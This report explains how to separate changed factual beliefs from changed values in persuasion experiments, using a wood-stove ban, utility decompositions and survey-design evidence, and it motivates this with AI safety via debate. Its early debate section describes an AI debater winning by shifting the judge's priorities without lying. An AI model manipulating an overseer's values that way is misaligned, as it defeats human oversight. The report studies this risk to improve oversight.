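# Separating changed factual beliefs from changed values in persuasion experiments

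## What a change of verdict is made of

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers show an argument to one randomly chosen group and nothing to another, then ask both groups what they think of a policy. Their opinions depend partly on what they expect the policy to do and partly on how much they care about those effects. An argument can change either or both, but most experiments record only the final opinion. Attempts to separate the two draw on survey research, decision theory and causal inference. The basic arithmetic comes from demographers and labour economists, who developed it to explain gaps in death rates and wages.

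The distinction has become practically important in AI safety because of a proposal called debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that understand more than their supervisors do. Two systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors, and the hope is that training on this game rewards honesty.

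"AI Safety via Debate" uses a choice of holiday as its running example. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge favours Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again. The judge's taste for warm places stays the same throughout, and each change of mind comes from a new fact.

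Many questions that people might want to put to such systems depend on values as well as facts. Whether a city should ban wood stoves depends on facts about smoke, but also on a trade-off between health and heating bills over which well-informed people disagree. A debater might win by telling the judge something true about smoke, or by getting the judge to care more about deaths and less about bills than they did an hour earlier. The rules of the game don't distinguish between these two kinds of win. Irving and colleagues rest their case on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but a debater can shift the judge's priorities without lying, which may leave the opponent with nothing to refute.

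Not every change of values is a fault. Irving and colleagues wondered whether debate could talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments", and left that question to experiments. Still, anyone who relies on the verdict has reason to ask whether the winner informed the judge or changed what the judge cares about.

When a question has a right answer, informing judges makes them more accurate, which an experiment can measure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement on obscure technical subjects, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The judges chose and gave their confidence both before and after reading a debate between two copies of the same AI model. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy can't be measured this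 way in the wood stove case, because there is no answer key.

### Beliefs, values and the single question

A belief is what a person thinks is true, including how probable they think an outcome is. A value is how good or bad they consider an outcome, whatever its probability. Two judges can place exactly the same value on preventing a hundred deaths while one thinks a stove ban would almost certainly prevent them and the other thinks it almost certainly would not.

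Political scientists often use "value" more broadly than this report does. In *Preference Change in Competitive Political Environments*, Druckman and Lupia use it to mean a standing commitment that guides a person across situations, such as the conviction that people should provide for themselves, and they class such commitments as a kind of belief. Here, a value attaches to a particular outcome. Standing commitments help explain why a person rates an outcome as they do.

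Some values are derived, meaning that a person cares about something only because of what they believe it leads to. Most people object to a high heating bill, for example, because of the debt or the cold bedroom that follows. A derived value can change when only beliefs change, and this makes measurement harder than any other item on the list does.

Weight is how much one consideration counts against others in a judgment. Druckman and Lupia describe experiments on whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally, in which some people read about free speech, others about public safety, and others about both. Almost everyone already knows that speech and safety matter, but such a message can make one count for more. (In an early study, people who read both messages relied on whichever concern they had cared about more to begin with.) A change of weight should be classed as a change in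 values, because a message can cause it without telling people anything about what the policy will do. This is debatable, since reminding people of a concern they already had seems milder than giving them a new one.

A verdict is a judge's overall answer to a policy question, given as a score or a choice. The judge may be a person or an AI model. Survey researchers call the score a policy attitude. Tormala and Rucker, in *Attitudes*, describe an attitude as the extent to which people view something positively or negatively, and give support for a new law as one example. Verdicts are worth measuring, but researchers who measure them with only one question will have trouble explaining why they changed.

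The flat-tax experiment in Coppock (2021), *Persuasion in Parallel*, is typical. Participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, or read nothing, and then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Paul argued mainly that a flat tax is fair, but he also predicted that it would make the economy "roar" and promised to balance the budget. In a sample from an online labour market, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Coppock writes of experiments of this kind, "I know whether, but I don't know how." Here, readers may have come to expect faster growth, or to care more about everyone paying the same rate, and a single seven-point rating is consistent with either explanation.

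Researchers who guess at the missing part can end up in long disputes. Druckman and Lupia recount one over the Bush tax cuts, which two thirds of those with an opinion supported in a 2002 national survey. The political scientist Larry Bartels attributed the support to "simple ignorance", based on a statistical link between people's political knowledge and their view of the cuts. Lupia and other colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that among conservatives and Republicans, better-informed people supported the cuts at least as much as less-informed ones. Among liberals and Democrats, better-informed people were less supportive, but a substantial number of the best informed still approved. Bartels had assumed that more information would lead everyone to the same conclusion, which ruled out the possibility that informed people disagree because their values differ.

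Druckman and Lupia conclude that differing values drove much of the disagreement. But Lupia was a party to the dispute, and a general knowledge score does not measure what each person expected the tax cuts to do. A well-informed conservative and a well-informed liberal could differ over growth forecasts as easily as over fairness. Settling the matter would have required measuring people's growth expectations and their views on fairness separately.

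### A verdict as a sum

The expected-utility model of decision theory gives beliefs and values separate places. List the outcomes that matter to the judge, each described as a change from what would happen without the policy. For each outcome, let p be the probability the judge gives it if the policy goes ahead. Let u be its utility, meaning how good or bad the judge holds it to be, from −100 to +100. Support for the policy, S, is the sum of the products:

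S = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

If S is positive the judge favours the policy, if it is negative the judge opposes it, and at zero the judge is indifferent.

Political scientists use a similar formula. In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, Druckman (2022) writes an attitude as the sum of a person's evaluations of an object on several attributes, each multiplied by a salience weight, with the weights adding up to one. In his example, someone expects a housing development to help the economy and harm the environment. Their evaluation on the economic attribute is positive because they believe the project will help the economy and also care about the economy. Druckman's formula therefore separates weight from evaluation but combines belief and value within the evaluation. In the version with p and u, p contains only belief, and u contains everything to do with caring, including weight.

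Suppose a city wants a judge's verdict on banning wood stoves, and two AI systems argue the question. Before the debate, the judge assigns a probability of 0.4 and a utility of +50 to fewer winter deaths, and a probability of 0.6 and a utility of −50 to unaffordable heating for some households. Support is (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × −50) = −10, so the judge mildly opposes the ban.

After the debate, the judge assigns fewer winter deaths a probability of 0.7 and a utility of +60. The judge still assigns unaffordable heating a probability of 0.6, but its utility is now −40. Support has risen by 28 points to 42 − 24 = +18, so the judge has changed sides.

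To see where the 28 points come from, write Δp for the change in a probability and Δu for the change in a utility. The new product for an outcome is (p + Δp)(u + Δu), which multiplies out to pu + uΔp + pΔu + ΔpΔu. Subtract the old product, pu, and add up over the outcomes:

ΔS = Σ uΔp + Σ pΔu + Σ ΔpΔu

The belief part, Σ uΔp, is the effect of changing the probabilities while keeping the old utilities, and the value part, Σ pΔu, is the effect of changing the utilities while keeping the old probabilities. The remaining joint term, Σ ΔpΔu, is nonzero only if at least one outcome changed in both probability and utility.

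| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Belief part | Value part | Joint term | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer winter deaths | 0.4 → 0.7 | +50 → +60 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 22 |
| Unaffordable heating | 0.6 → 0.6 | −50 → −40 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | | 15 | 10 | 3 | 28 |

The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss: a change of belief moves the verdict only as far as the judge cares about the outcome. *When Information Affects Attitudes* reports a pattern that fits this. *When Information Affects Attitudes* describes experiments in which a language model identified the belief that each participant treated as central to an attitude, and participants then read a factual argument against that belief or against a less central one. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, but attacks on the central belief changed the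 attitude more. (Centrality is not quite the same thing as utility, so this is a likeness rather than a test.)

Conversely, an appeal to the value of human life won't increase a judge's support for the ban if the judge is certain that the ban would save nobody. The appeal may increase support later, though, once another argument convinces the judge that the ban might save lives.

Researchers need to measure probability and utility separately, because many combinations of the two produce the same verdict. Probabilities of 0.5 for both outcomes, with utilities of +40 and −60, also give −10.

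### The same arithmetic for death rates and wages

In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for explaining why two populations have different death rates. One population may be older, or people of the same age may die at different rates in the two places. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression-based version for wage gaps. Neither knew of Kitagawa's work, as Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) acknowledge in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. Many researchers now call these methods the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska object mildly to the merged name because Kitagawa's method and the Oaxaca-Blinder method coincide only under particular conditions.

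Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, sets out the three-part version. If men earn more than women on average, part of the gap arises because the two groups differ in characteristics such as education and experience. Another part arises because employers pay differently for the same characteristics, which appears in the regression as different coefficients. An interaction term accounts for both differences existing at once. Jann's formula becomes the one above if probabilities replace characteristics, utilities replace coefficients, and the judge before and after the debate replaces the two groups.

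Comparing two dates instead of two groups is a standard use of the method. *Changes in catastrophic health expenditure in post-conflict Sierra Leone*, for instance, uses it to compare the share of households that spent more than a tenth of their budget on health care in 2003 and 2011.

A labour economist has to estimate the coefficients, whereas the judge in the stove case states the probabilities and utilities directly, so no regression is needed. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) explains that the original method assumes a linear relation between characteristics and outcome. The stove case also assumes linearity, but there the assumption is that the judge's real verdict follows the sum.

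### Who gets the joint term

Substituting the new numbers in sequence absorbs the three leftover points out of 28, but the split between beliefs and values then depends on the order. If the new probabilities go in first, support rises by 15, from −10 to +5, and the new utilities add another 13. If the utilities go in first, support rises by 10, from −10 to 0, and the probabilities add 18. The judge's answers are the same in both calculations, yet beliefs account for 54% of the change in the first and 64% in the second. *Explaining the Decline of Child Mortality in 44 Developing Countries* (2020) likewise cautions that the order generally matters when coefficients are substituted one at a time.

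Splitting the joint term equally avoids choosing between the two sequences. It gives 16.5 points to beliefs and 11.5 to values, the average of the two sequences' results. Kitagawa's two-part method does this by using averages as weights. In the stove case, the rise of 0.3 in the probability of fewer deaths is multiplied by the average utility of 55, which makes 16.5. The result is symmetrical and easy to report, but the symmetry is the analyst's choice and doesn't reflect anything in the judge's thinking.

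*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) offers a good argument for keeping the interaction as a separate term. A cup of instant coffee needs both powder and water. If an analyst must credit the pleasure of drinking it to one ingredient, the credit will depend on which went into the cup first, which makes no sense. The interaction is likewise a joint effect. The three-part version also requires no assumption about which change came first.

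The joint term can also be large. A judge who has barely thought about some outcome might give it a probability of 0.1 and a utility of +10 before the debate, and 0.8 and +80 afterward. The outcome's contribution to support rises from 1 to 64. The belief part of that change is 7, the value part is 7, and the joint term is 49. Splitting the joint term equally would credit beliefs and values with 31.5 points each, which hides the fact that either change alone would have added only 7. Reporting all three parts is less neat but much more informative. Debaters who introduce an unfamiliar consideration, and argue both that it is likely and that it is terrible, will produce results like this one.

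### Changing the score and changing the side

If the verdict is a choice, dividing the change in score into shares for belief and value does not show which change decided it. In the stove case, the change of belief alone would have raised support for the ban from −10 to +5, enough to turn the judge from an opponent into a supporter. The change of value alone would have raised it only to 0, leaving the judge indifferent.

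The answer changes if the judge also dislikes bans as such, by a steady 10 points that the debate does not affect. Support then starts at −20 and ends at +8. The three parts are still 15, 10 and 3, but the change of belief alone would have raised support only to −5, and the change of value alone only to −10. This judge switches sides only because both changed. A study of debate should therefore report what each change would have done by itself, alongside the parts in points, since whoever trains or relies on the debaters will usually act on the judge's choice.

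### Utilities that stay comparable

All of this assumes that +50 means the same amount of good before and after the debate. A similar assumption is fairly safe for probabilities, because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings, but someone has to define what the numbers on a utility scale mean.

Both utilities in the example rose by exactly 10, fewer winter deaths from +50 to +60 and unaffordable heating from −50 to −40. A judge whose values had not changed, but who now rated everything ten points higher, would give the same answers. In that case the real change in support would be 15, all of it from changed beliefs, and the other 13 points would come only from how the judge used the rating scale. A similar problem arises if the judge stretches the scale. If +50 became +60 and −50 became −60 only because the judge used bigger numbers afterwards, the calculation would give a value part of −2 and a joint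 term of 3, even though the judge's values had not changed.

The remedy is to tie the scale to the same anchors before and after the debate. Zero might stand for a winter just like the last one, +100 for some specified great benefit to the city, and −100 for some specified disaster. The anchors should be things the debaters have no reason to discuss, because a debate that changes how the judge feels about an anchor shifts the ratings of everything else. Having the judge rate a few unrelated outcomes both times also helps. If those ratings rise by 10 as well, we should put little trust in the change in the stove utilities.

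Jann warns, in discussing wages, that some parts of a detailed decomposition depend on where a variable has its zero, so they are meaningful only if that zero is a natural one. The stove case has a similar problem, even when the judge uses the scale consistently. Adding 10 to every utility, before and after, raises the belief part from 15 to 18 because the total probability of the two outcomes rose from 1.0 to 1.3. The total can change because the outcomes can occur together. If the listed outcomes excluded each other and covered every possibility, their probabilities would always add up to one, and adding 10 would not change the belief part.

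If the anchors hold and the utilities really did move, one explanation is that the judge changed the weights. Suppose the judge rates the health benefit at 100 and the heating problem at −100 when considering each by itself, and at first gives health and household budgets a weight of 0.5 each. The utilities are then +50 and −50. If a debater persuades the judge to weight health at 0.6 and budgets at 0.4, the utilities become +60 and −40, as in the example, even though the judge thinks deaths and debt are each just as bad as before.

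Another explanation is that part of the movement comes from a changed belief that looks like a changed value. Suppose the judge gives the expense of unaffordable heating a utility of −20. The judge also fears that people will fall ill in cold homes, an outcome with a utility of −60, and thinks this has a one-in-two chance of happening if heating becomes unaffordable. The total utility of "unaffordable heating" is then −20 − 30 = −50. A debater explains that the city will open warm public rooms, and the judge lowers the chance of illness to one in three. The total rises by 10 to −20 − 20 = −40, even though the judge gives expense and illness the same utilities as before.

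If the study had listed illness from cold as a separate outcome, the overall probability of illness would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, adding 6 points to the belief part. The 28 points would then have divided into 21 for beliefs, 4 for values and 3 for the joint term, instead of the 15, 10 and 3 from the shorter list. The judge is the same in both calculations, which differ only in how finely the researcher described the outcomes.

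This problem can't be fully solved, since people rarely know exactly which of their values are derived. Listing outcomes close to what the judge cares about for its own sake reduces it, as does describing those outcomes precisely. If the judge takes "fewer winter deaths" to mean ten fewer deaths before the debate and two hundred fewer after it, the utility they assign will jump for a purely factual reason. The wording "at least fifty fewer deaths each winter" leaves less room for that.

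### Judges whom the sum does not fit

Some people reach verdicts by applying a rule rather than adding up outcomes. A judge may hold that a government must not forbid people to heat their homes with what they already own, whatever the death toll. A researcher can try to represent such a rule by listing the ban itself as an outcome with a probability of 1 and a utility of, say, −30. This works if the judge would set the rule aside when enough lives were at stake, but no finite utility can represent an absolute rule. If a debater convinces a judge to abandon an absolute rule, the verdict can flip while every listed probability and utility stays the same. The verdict can also flip because the judge learns a fact, such as that the ban covers only new stoves, and decides that the rule never applied.

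Other judges refuse the trade-off. Irving and colleagues allow for this in their holiday example, where a debater may argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. A judge who thinks the same of deaths and heating bills has no S to decompose. If asked for a number, that judge will probably give one out of politeness, and the calculation will include it like any other.

Adding also assumes that the value of one outcome doesn't depend on the others. Someone might tolerate high heating bills if they lead to cleaner air but find them outrageous if they achieve nothing. The formal solution is to list every combination of outcomes and give each its own probability and utility. Two outcomes make four combinations, but ten make 1,024, which is too many for a judge to rate.

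Even when the sum fits, the decomposition does not identify causes. An appeal to values may lead a judge to care more about deaths and then to find the studies on smoke more convincing. The higher probability is counted in the belief part, although the appeal to values caused it. The reverse can also happen, when a striking fact leads someone to care about a problem they had ignored.

A verdict can also change for reasons that are not on the list of outcomes. One is a cue about who supports a policy. Coppock separates such cues from persuasive information because learning that congressional Republicans back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. If the judge's stated support for the stove ban rose by 35 points while the calculated sum rose by 28, the other 7 might reflect a cue, an outcome the researcher forgot, or noise in the answers.

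It would be a mistake to attribute those 7 points to values just because measured beliefs don't explain them. Wage researchers have long made the same mistake. They often read the unexplained part of a pay gap as discrimination, but Jann points out that it also contains the effect of every relevant difference between the groups that nobody measured.

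## Writing separate questions about facts and values

To tell how much of a change in verdict comes from changed beliefs and how much from changed values, researchers need separate questions about each judge's probabilities and utilities, asked before and after the debate. In a belief item, they state a claim that someone could check and ask how likely it is to be true. In a value item, they describe an outcome, tell the judge to treat it as certain, and ask how good or bad it would be. Many questions that seem to measure only beliefs or only values actually measure both.

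### Items for the stove ban

A usable belief item for the stove case is "If the city bans wood stoves, how likely is it that between 50 and 100 fewer residents will die each winter than without the ban?" The judge answers from 0 to 100 percent. The item compares winters with and without the ban because a judge who expects mild winters might otherwise predict fewer deaths while thinking the ban useless. It includes an upper limit because, if the wording were "at least 50", a judge could give the same answer while expecting the ban to prevent 50 deaths before the debate and 200 after it. Other ranges need separate items.

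Nobody can observe the winters the city would have had without the ban, so the claim can be checked only against epidemiologists' estimates of the difference. A researcher could make it more concrete by asking what the city health department will report. But a judge who distrusts the department might then give a low probability regardless of what they believe about smoke.

The matching value item is "Suppose that between 50 and 100 fewer residents die each winter, and nothing else in the city changes. How good or bad would that be?" The judge answers on the anchored scale from −100 to +100. The item leaves out the ban because a judge who resents bans might otherwise rate the saved lives lower. For heating, the researcher can ask how good or bad it would be if 1,000 more households spent over a tenth of their income on heat but nobody fell ill from the cold. Illness has its own item, so the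 last condition keeps the judge from counting it twice.

"Saving lives is important" is also a value item, but a poor one, because nearly everyone strongly agrees with it from the start and an appeal to the value of life can't raise their answers. Averaging the answers to two or three versions of each item also helps, because noise in a single answer will bias any later mediation analysis.

### Items that mix the two

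| Faulty item | Belief item to use instead | Value item to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| "The ban would be harmful." | How likely is it that the ban would make 1,000 more households spend over a tenth of their income on heat? | Suppose 1,000 more households did so. How bad would that be? |
| "How worried are you about wood smoke?" | How likely is it that smoke causes between 50 and 100 deaths in the city each winter? | How bad are between 50 and 100 such deaths each winter? |
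| "Clean air matters." | How likely is it that smoke at today's level causes lung disease? | Suppose smoke harmed nobody's health. How good would it be to have less of it? |
| "The ban is unfair to poor households." | How likely is it that the poorest fifth would lose a larger share of their income than the richest fifth? | Suppose two policies have the same benefits and total cost, but the poor pay most of the cost of one. How much worse is that one? |

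Agreement with "The ban would be harmful" depends on both what respondents expect the ban to do and how bad they consider those effects, so the statement has the same defect as a single question about support for the ban.

Questions about worry and importance are easier to mistake for value items. People worry more about an outcome when they think it is more likely and also when they think it is worse, so a worry score behaves roughly like the product of probability and utility. Similarly, a judge who learns that wood smoke kills a hundred people a year instead of ten will probably call it a more important problem, without caring any more about each death.

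Words such as "fair" and "cruel" both describe and evaluate (philosophers call them thick concepts). Someone who calls the ban unfair to poor households usually means that those households would lose more than others and that this is wrong. A debater can change someone's answer by disputing either part. In the flat-tax experiment, Rand Paul claimed that a flat tax is fair, and a reader could likewise doubt either that everyone would really pay the same rate or that equal rates are just.

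Researchers can fix such an item by splitting it into a belief item for the description and a value item for the evaluation, as in the last row of the table. Some philosophers doubt that thick concepts can be split this way without losing something. Someone might think the ban is unlikely to cause much suffering, and mind that amount of suffering very little, yet still call it cruel to confiscate an old man's stove. Researchers can keep the original word in an extra item and check whether answers to it change when answers to the two new items don't, but they shouldn't count it as a belief or a value.

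Thick words such as "discrimination" can also spoil belief items. Some people apply the word to any unequal treatment and others only to treatment they consider wrong, so two people who agree about how employers behave can disagree about how much discrimination there is.

### Checking for derived values

"Clean air matters" is faulty for another reason. It contains no prediction and sounds like a plain statement of value, but many people value clean air because they believe dirty air makes people ill.

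Researchers can test whether a rating depends on a supposed consequence by asking the judge to rate the outcome as if that consequence were absent. Suppose a judge rates having cleaner air at +70 before the debate and +85 after it. Both times, the researcher also asks for a rating on the assumption that smoke harms nobody's health, and both times the judge answers +15. The 15-point increase must then depend on the health benefits the judge attributes to clean air. It could reflect either a stronger belief that smoke is dangerous or a greater concern for health, and researchers need the items about deaths and illness to tell which.

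If the answer under the assumption had risen from +15 to +30 instead, the judge would have come to care more about clean air for some reason other than health. That reason may be another derived value. For example, the judge may now think that clear skies attract tourists, and the researcher can then ask again with tourism removed. The researcher could keep removing consequences for a long time, but a debate study can reasonably stop once neither debater discusses any that remain.

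The method works only if people can imagine the assumption and predict their own reaction to it. Some judges will find harmless smoke too odd to take seriously and will keep rating ordinary smoke. Others may mispredict what they would care about. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, compared such predictions with actual answers. They told one group a fact relevant to a moral or political view and asked for the view. They gave another group the same fact as a hypothetical and asked what their view would be if it were true. They used the comparison to look for motivated reasoning, since someone who accepts an implication in the abstract may resist it on learning that the fact is real. A judge who says "I wouldn't care about smoke if it were harmless" may likewise find a new reason to care when told that it is harmless.

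### General value scales

Researchers could use one of psychology's well-tested questionnaires about values instead of writing new items. The best known come from Shalom Schwartz, who sorted people's aims into ten broad kinds, such as security, tradition and benevolence. In one version, respondents read short descriptions of people, for instance someone who thinks it is important to live in safe surroundings, and say how much each person resembles them.

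Answers to such scales are fairly stable over time, and the items don't mention stoves, smoke or heating, so new information about smoke is unlikely to change them. But a debater could persuade a judge to give winter deaths twice as much weight against heating bills without changing how much the judge claims to resemble someone who likes safe surroundings. Researchers who relied on a general scale might then find no change in values and wrongly conclude that the debater had persuaded the judge by informing them. It is also unclear which position a general value supports on a particular issue. A judge who cares about security could favour the ban because smoke is dangerous or oppose it because a stove still works in a power cut.

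Issue-specific items can detect the change of weight, but factual beliefs easily affect the answers, as the clean-air item shows. The sensible design gives the general scale once, before the debate, and the issue-specific items both before and after. The general scale then helps explain which judges respond to which appeals. Repeating it after the debate is useful mainly to check for broader effects. It would be surprising if a debate about stoves made judges more attached to tradition in general, but anyone planning to rely on the debaters should want to know if it did.

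### How value questions change factual answers

Even well-written items can interfere with each other when one person answers both sets. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, tested whether thinking about a moral question changes the answers people then give about facts. They surveyed 1,863 people in the United States in January 2020, using a nationally representative sample from the online platform Prolific. For each of six topics they wrote a moral statement and a factual one:

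| Topic | Moral statement, in brief | Factual statement, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Migration | People should be free to move between countries | Free movement of labour benefits every country economically |
| Animal welfare | Eating animals is wrong | Animals feel less pain than humans |
| Gender equality | Policymakers should aim for gender equality | Discrimination is the main reason women earn less than men |
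| Abortion | Abortion should be legal | Women suffer more distress after an abortion than after a miscarriage |
| Prostitution | Prostitution should be illegal | Liberal prostitution laws make trafficking easier |
| Same-sex marriage | Gay couples should have equal rights | Societies that allow same-sex marriage are happier |

Participants rated their agreement with the moral statements and the likelihood of the factual ones, each on a five-point scale. To test the effect of question order, 385 of the participants rated all six moral statements and then the factual ones, while another 375 rated only the factual ones. Barron and colleagues gave neither group any new information, so any difference in the factual ratings had to come from having just answered the moral questions.

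Overall, the two groups' factual answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.09). The moral questions also did not spread out factual answers more on topics where values were more divided. But a clear difference appeared when Barron and colleagues separated the political left from the right. They coded the factual answers so that higher numbers supported the position usual on the left. Among people who saw only the factual statements, the left scored 0.27 points higher than the right. Among people who answered the moral questions first, the gap was 0.47 points, because the right scored about 0.12 lower and the left about 0.08 higher than in the facts-only group. These shifts largely cancelled out in the overall figures.

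The finding is fairly solid, with some qualifications. Barron and colleagues preregistered the prediction but not the regression they used to test it. They asked people to place themselves on the left or right only after the moral questions, which could have affected the answer. To check this, they repeated the analysis with party affiliation and 2016 vote, which Prolific had recorded separately, and got similar results. They deliberately chose facts on which scientists have no clear consensus, so the effect may be smaller for better-established facts.

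The moral statements raise a more awkward problem, because five of the six concern what the law or government policy should be. Whether prostitution should be illegal depends partly on whether legal prostitution increases trafficking, which is the subject of the paired factual item. Such statements are closer to political verdicts than to values. The experiment therefore shows that asking people for political verdicts shifts their factual answers toward their own side. An item about how bad it is when someone is trafficked might have a weaker effect, or none. Barron and colleagues note that raising a moral debate may also bring the political issue to mind.

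Barron and colleagues assigned the other 1,103 participants to three groups that tested other influences. Every participant could divide $3 between themselves and a charity linked to one of the topics. One group saw this choice while they were still answering, which gave them a reason to adopt beliefs that excused keeping the money. Another group knew that people in the third group would see their answers before deciding on a donation. Neither arrangement detectably changed the factual answers. Barron and colleagues take this as a sign that people answered sincerely, though $3 is a small incentive to do otherwise.

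### Choosing an order

A debate study should ask about facts before asking about values or the verdict. If the verdict comes first, a judge who has just declared support for the stove ban may raise their estimate of the deaths it would prevent. The researcher would then record a change of belief caused by the questionnaire.

Asking the questions in the same order before and after the debate removes part of the problem, because an order effect that is equally strong both times cancels out when the researcher subtracts one set of answers from the other. If the debate strengthens the effect, as a heated argument about values might, some of it will remain. Barron and colleagues tested only whether questions about values change later answers about facts, not the reverse. Asking about facts first therefore protects the factual answers, but it may still influence the answers about values.

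One remedy is to randomise the order, so that half the judges answer belief items first and half answer value items first. This is easy to set up and lets the researcher estimate the interference, but it doesn't remove it, and a small study is likely to miss it. Barron and colleagues found a widening of 0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.067, from 760 people who each answered on six topics. With 190 people and everything else the same, the standard error would double to about 0.13, and a widening of 0.20 points could easily be chance. The researcher also has to analyse supporters and opponents of the ban separately, since a comparison of averages could miss movements in opposite directions.

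Judges can also answer the belief items in one session and the value items in another a week later, by which time they will have forgotten most of the first set. This works well before the debate, although some participants won't come back. It works badly after the debate, because the effects of an argument may fade within the week, or a news story about smoke may change the judge's views. The researcher would then be combining probabilities and utilities measured a week apart, which the judge may never have held at the same time.

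The cleanest remedy is to split the sample, giving belief items to one random half and value items to the other. Neither set can then affect answers to the other, but no judge supplies both a probability and a utility, and using group averages instead can give the wrong sum. Suppose one judge gives an outcome a probability of 0.8 and a utility of +80, and another gives it 0.2 and +20. The outcome contributes 64 to the first judge's support and 4 to the second's, an average of 34, but the average probability times the average utility is 0.5 × 50 = 25. The figures differ because the judge who thinks the outcome more likely also values it more, and Barron and colleagues found such a link between factual and moral answers. A split sample also can't show which judges changed sides because of beliefs and which because of values.

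For a study of human judges, I would combine these methods by having most judges answer belief items, then value items, then give the verdict. A smaller random group would answer the value items first, and another would give only a verdict.

The last group is there because listing one's reasons can change the conclusion, and a judge who has just rated every outcome may try to give a verdict that matches the ratings. This is easier to solve with an AI judge, since the researcher can ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation as it stood at the end of the debate, so that no answer affects another.

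### Factual answers that signal loyalty

People sometimes answer a clear factual question as if it asked for their opinion. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked supporters of the two main American parties about matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They used two national surveys, in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. Under ordinary conditions, 39.6% of answers were wrong in a direction that flattered the person's own party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. When they offered $1 or $2 for each correct answer, the difference fell to 6.1 points.

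The 2008 survey also included an on-screen message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and asking people to be as accurate as they could. The message worked about as well as payment. The difference was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. Mentioning President Bush in the questions seemed to increase the bias and to make both payment and the message less effective, but the loss of effectiveness was not statistically significant.

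Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found much the same with smaller payments, which in one experiment ranged from ten cents to a dollar per correct answer. They also paid some participants for admitting that they didn't know, which narrowed the gap between the parties further. They concluded that the gap in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

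Payment clearly changes answers, but researchers disagree about what the paid answers reveal. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, give several explanations for the gap between the parties' answers. For example, a Republican might say that unemployment rose under President Obama, when it fell. They may know the truth and say otherwise to support their party, which Bullock and Lenz call cheerleading. They may not know, and search their memory in a way that turns up mostly bad news about Obama. Or they may be guessing honestly, because they believe Republicans manage the economy better.

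When offered money for a correct answer, a cheerleader (someone who knowingly gives the answer that favors their party) reports what they already believed. Someone who was searching their memory carelessly may search harder and form a new belief on the spot. Both give a more accurate answer, so the improvement alone can't show whether a respondent revealed an existing belief or formed a new one. Payment may have no effect on someone who was guessing honestly.

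For the decomposition, the researcher wants the probability that the judge actually used in reaching the verdict. For a cheerleader, that is probably the paid answer. Malka and Adelman note in *Expressive Survey Responding* that some scholars found the results reassuring because people who knowingly give a wrong answer in a survey can still act on the right one. For the careless searcher, the unpaid answer may be the better guide, because nobody paid them to think hard about the verdict either.

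Other evidence suggests that many partisan answers are sincere. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) reports on a study in which payment reduced the divide only slightly. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans swapped their views of the economy. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes research in which the political scientist Matthew Graham attributes the swap to differences in judgment, not exaggeration. So it would be wrong to discount every convenient factual answer as a show of loyalty.

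Judges in a debate may feel loyal to a party, a debater or the verdict they have given. Suppose an appeal to values persuades the judge in the stove case, who then reports a probability of 0.7 for fewer winter deaths to support the new position but privately still believes it is 0.4. With the old utility of +50, the calculation wrongly attributes 15 points to beliefs.

Paying for correct answers is hard here because nobody yet knows what the ban would do. Researchers could pay for forecasts once the results are known, using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, but that could take years. The accuracy message can be used without knowing the correct answers. Researchers could show it to a random half of the judges, after the debate and just before the belief items, to test whether the belief part depends on how seriously people take the questions. If the belief part is smaller among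 judges who see the message, some of the apparent change in belief probably reflected loyalty or careless guessing.

### Scales that change meaning after the argument

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that the judge reads the questions the same way both times. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, point out that researchers have paid little attention to whether the meaning of reported beliefs changes over time. A debate could change that meaning within an hour. A judge who calls the smoke problem "serious" at the start may learn that other cities have it ten times worse, and afterward call it "moderate" while holding the same view of the local air. Health researchers use the term "response shift" for a similar problem, in which patients rate their quality of life by a different standard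 after an illness.

Asking for beliefs as numbers avoids the problem that a judge might use "likely" to mean 60% before the debate and 80% after hearing two debaters argue over statistics. To measure values, a researcher can use fixed anchors and can also describe an imaginary town in full, including its smoke, deaths and heating bills, for the judge to rate before and after the debate. The description contains all the facts, so new information about the real city shouldn't affect the rating. If the rating changes anyway, either the judge's values have changed or the judge is using the scale differently. Ratings of towns with problems unrelated to stoves help to distinguish the two, as do ratings of unrelated outcomes.

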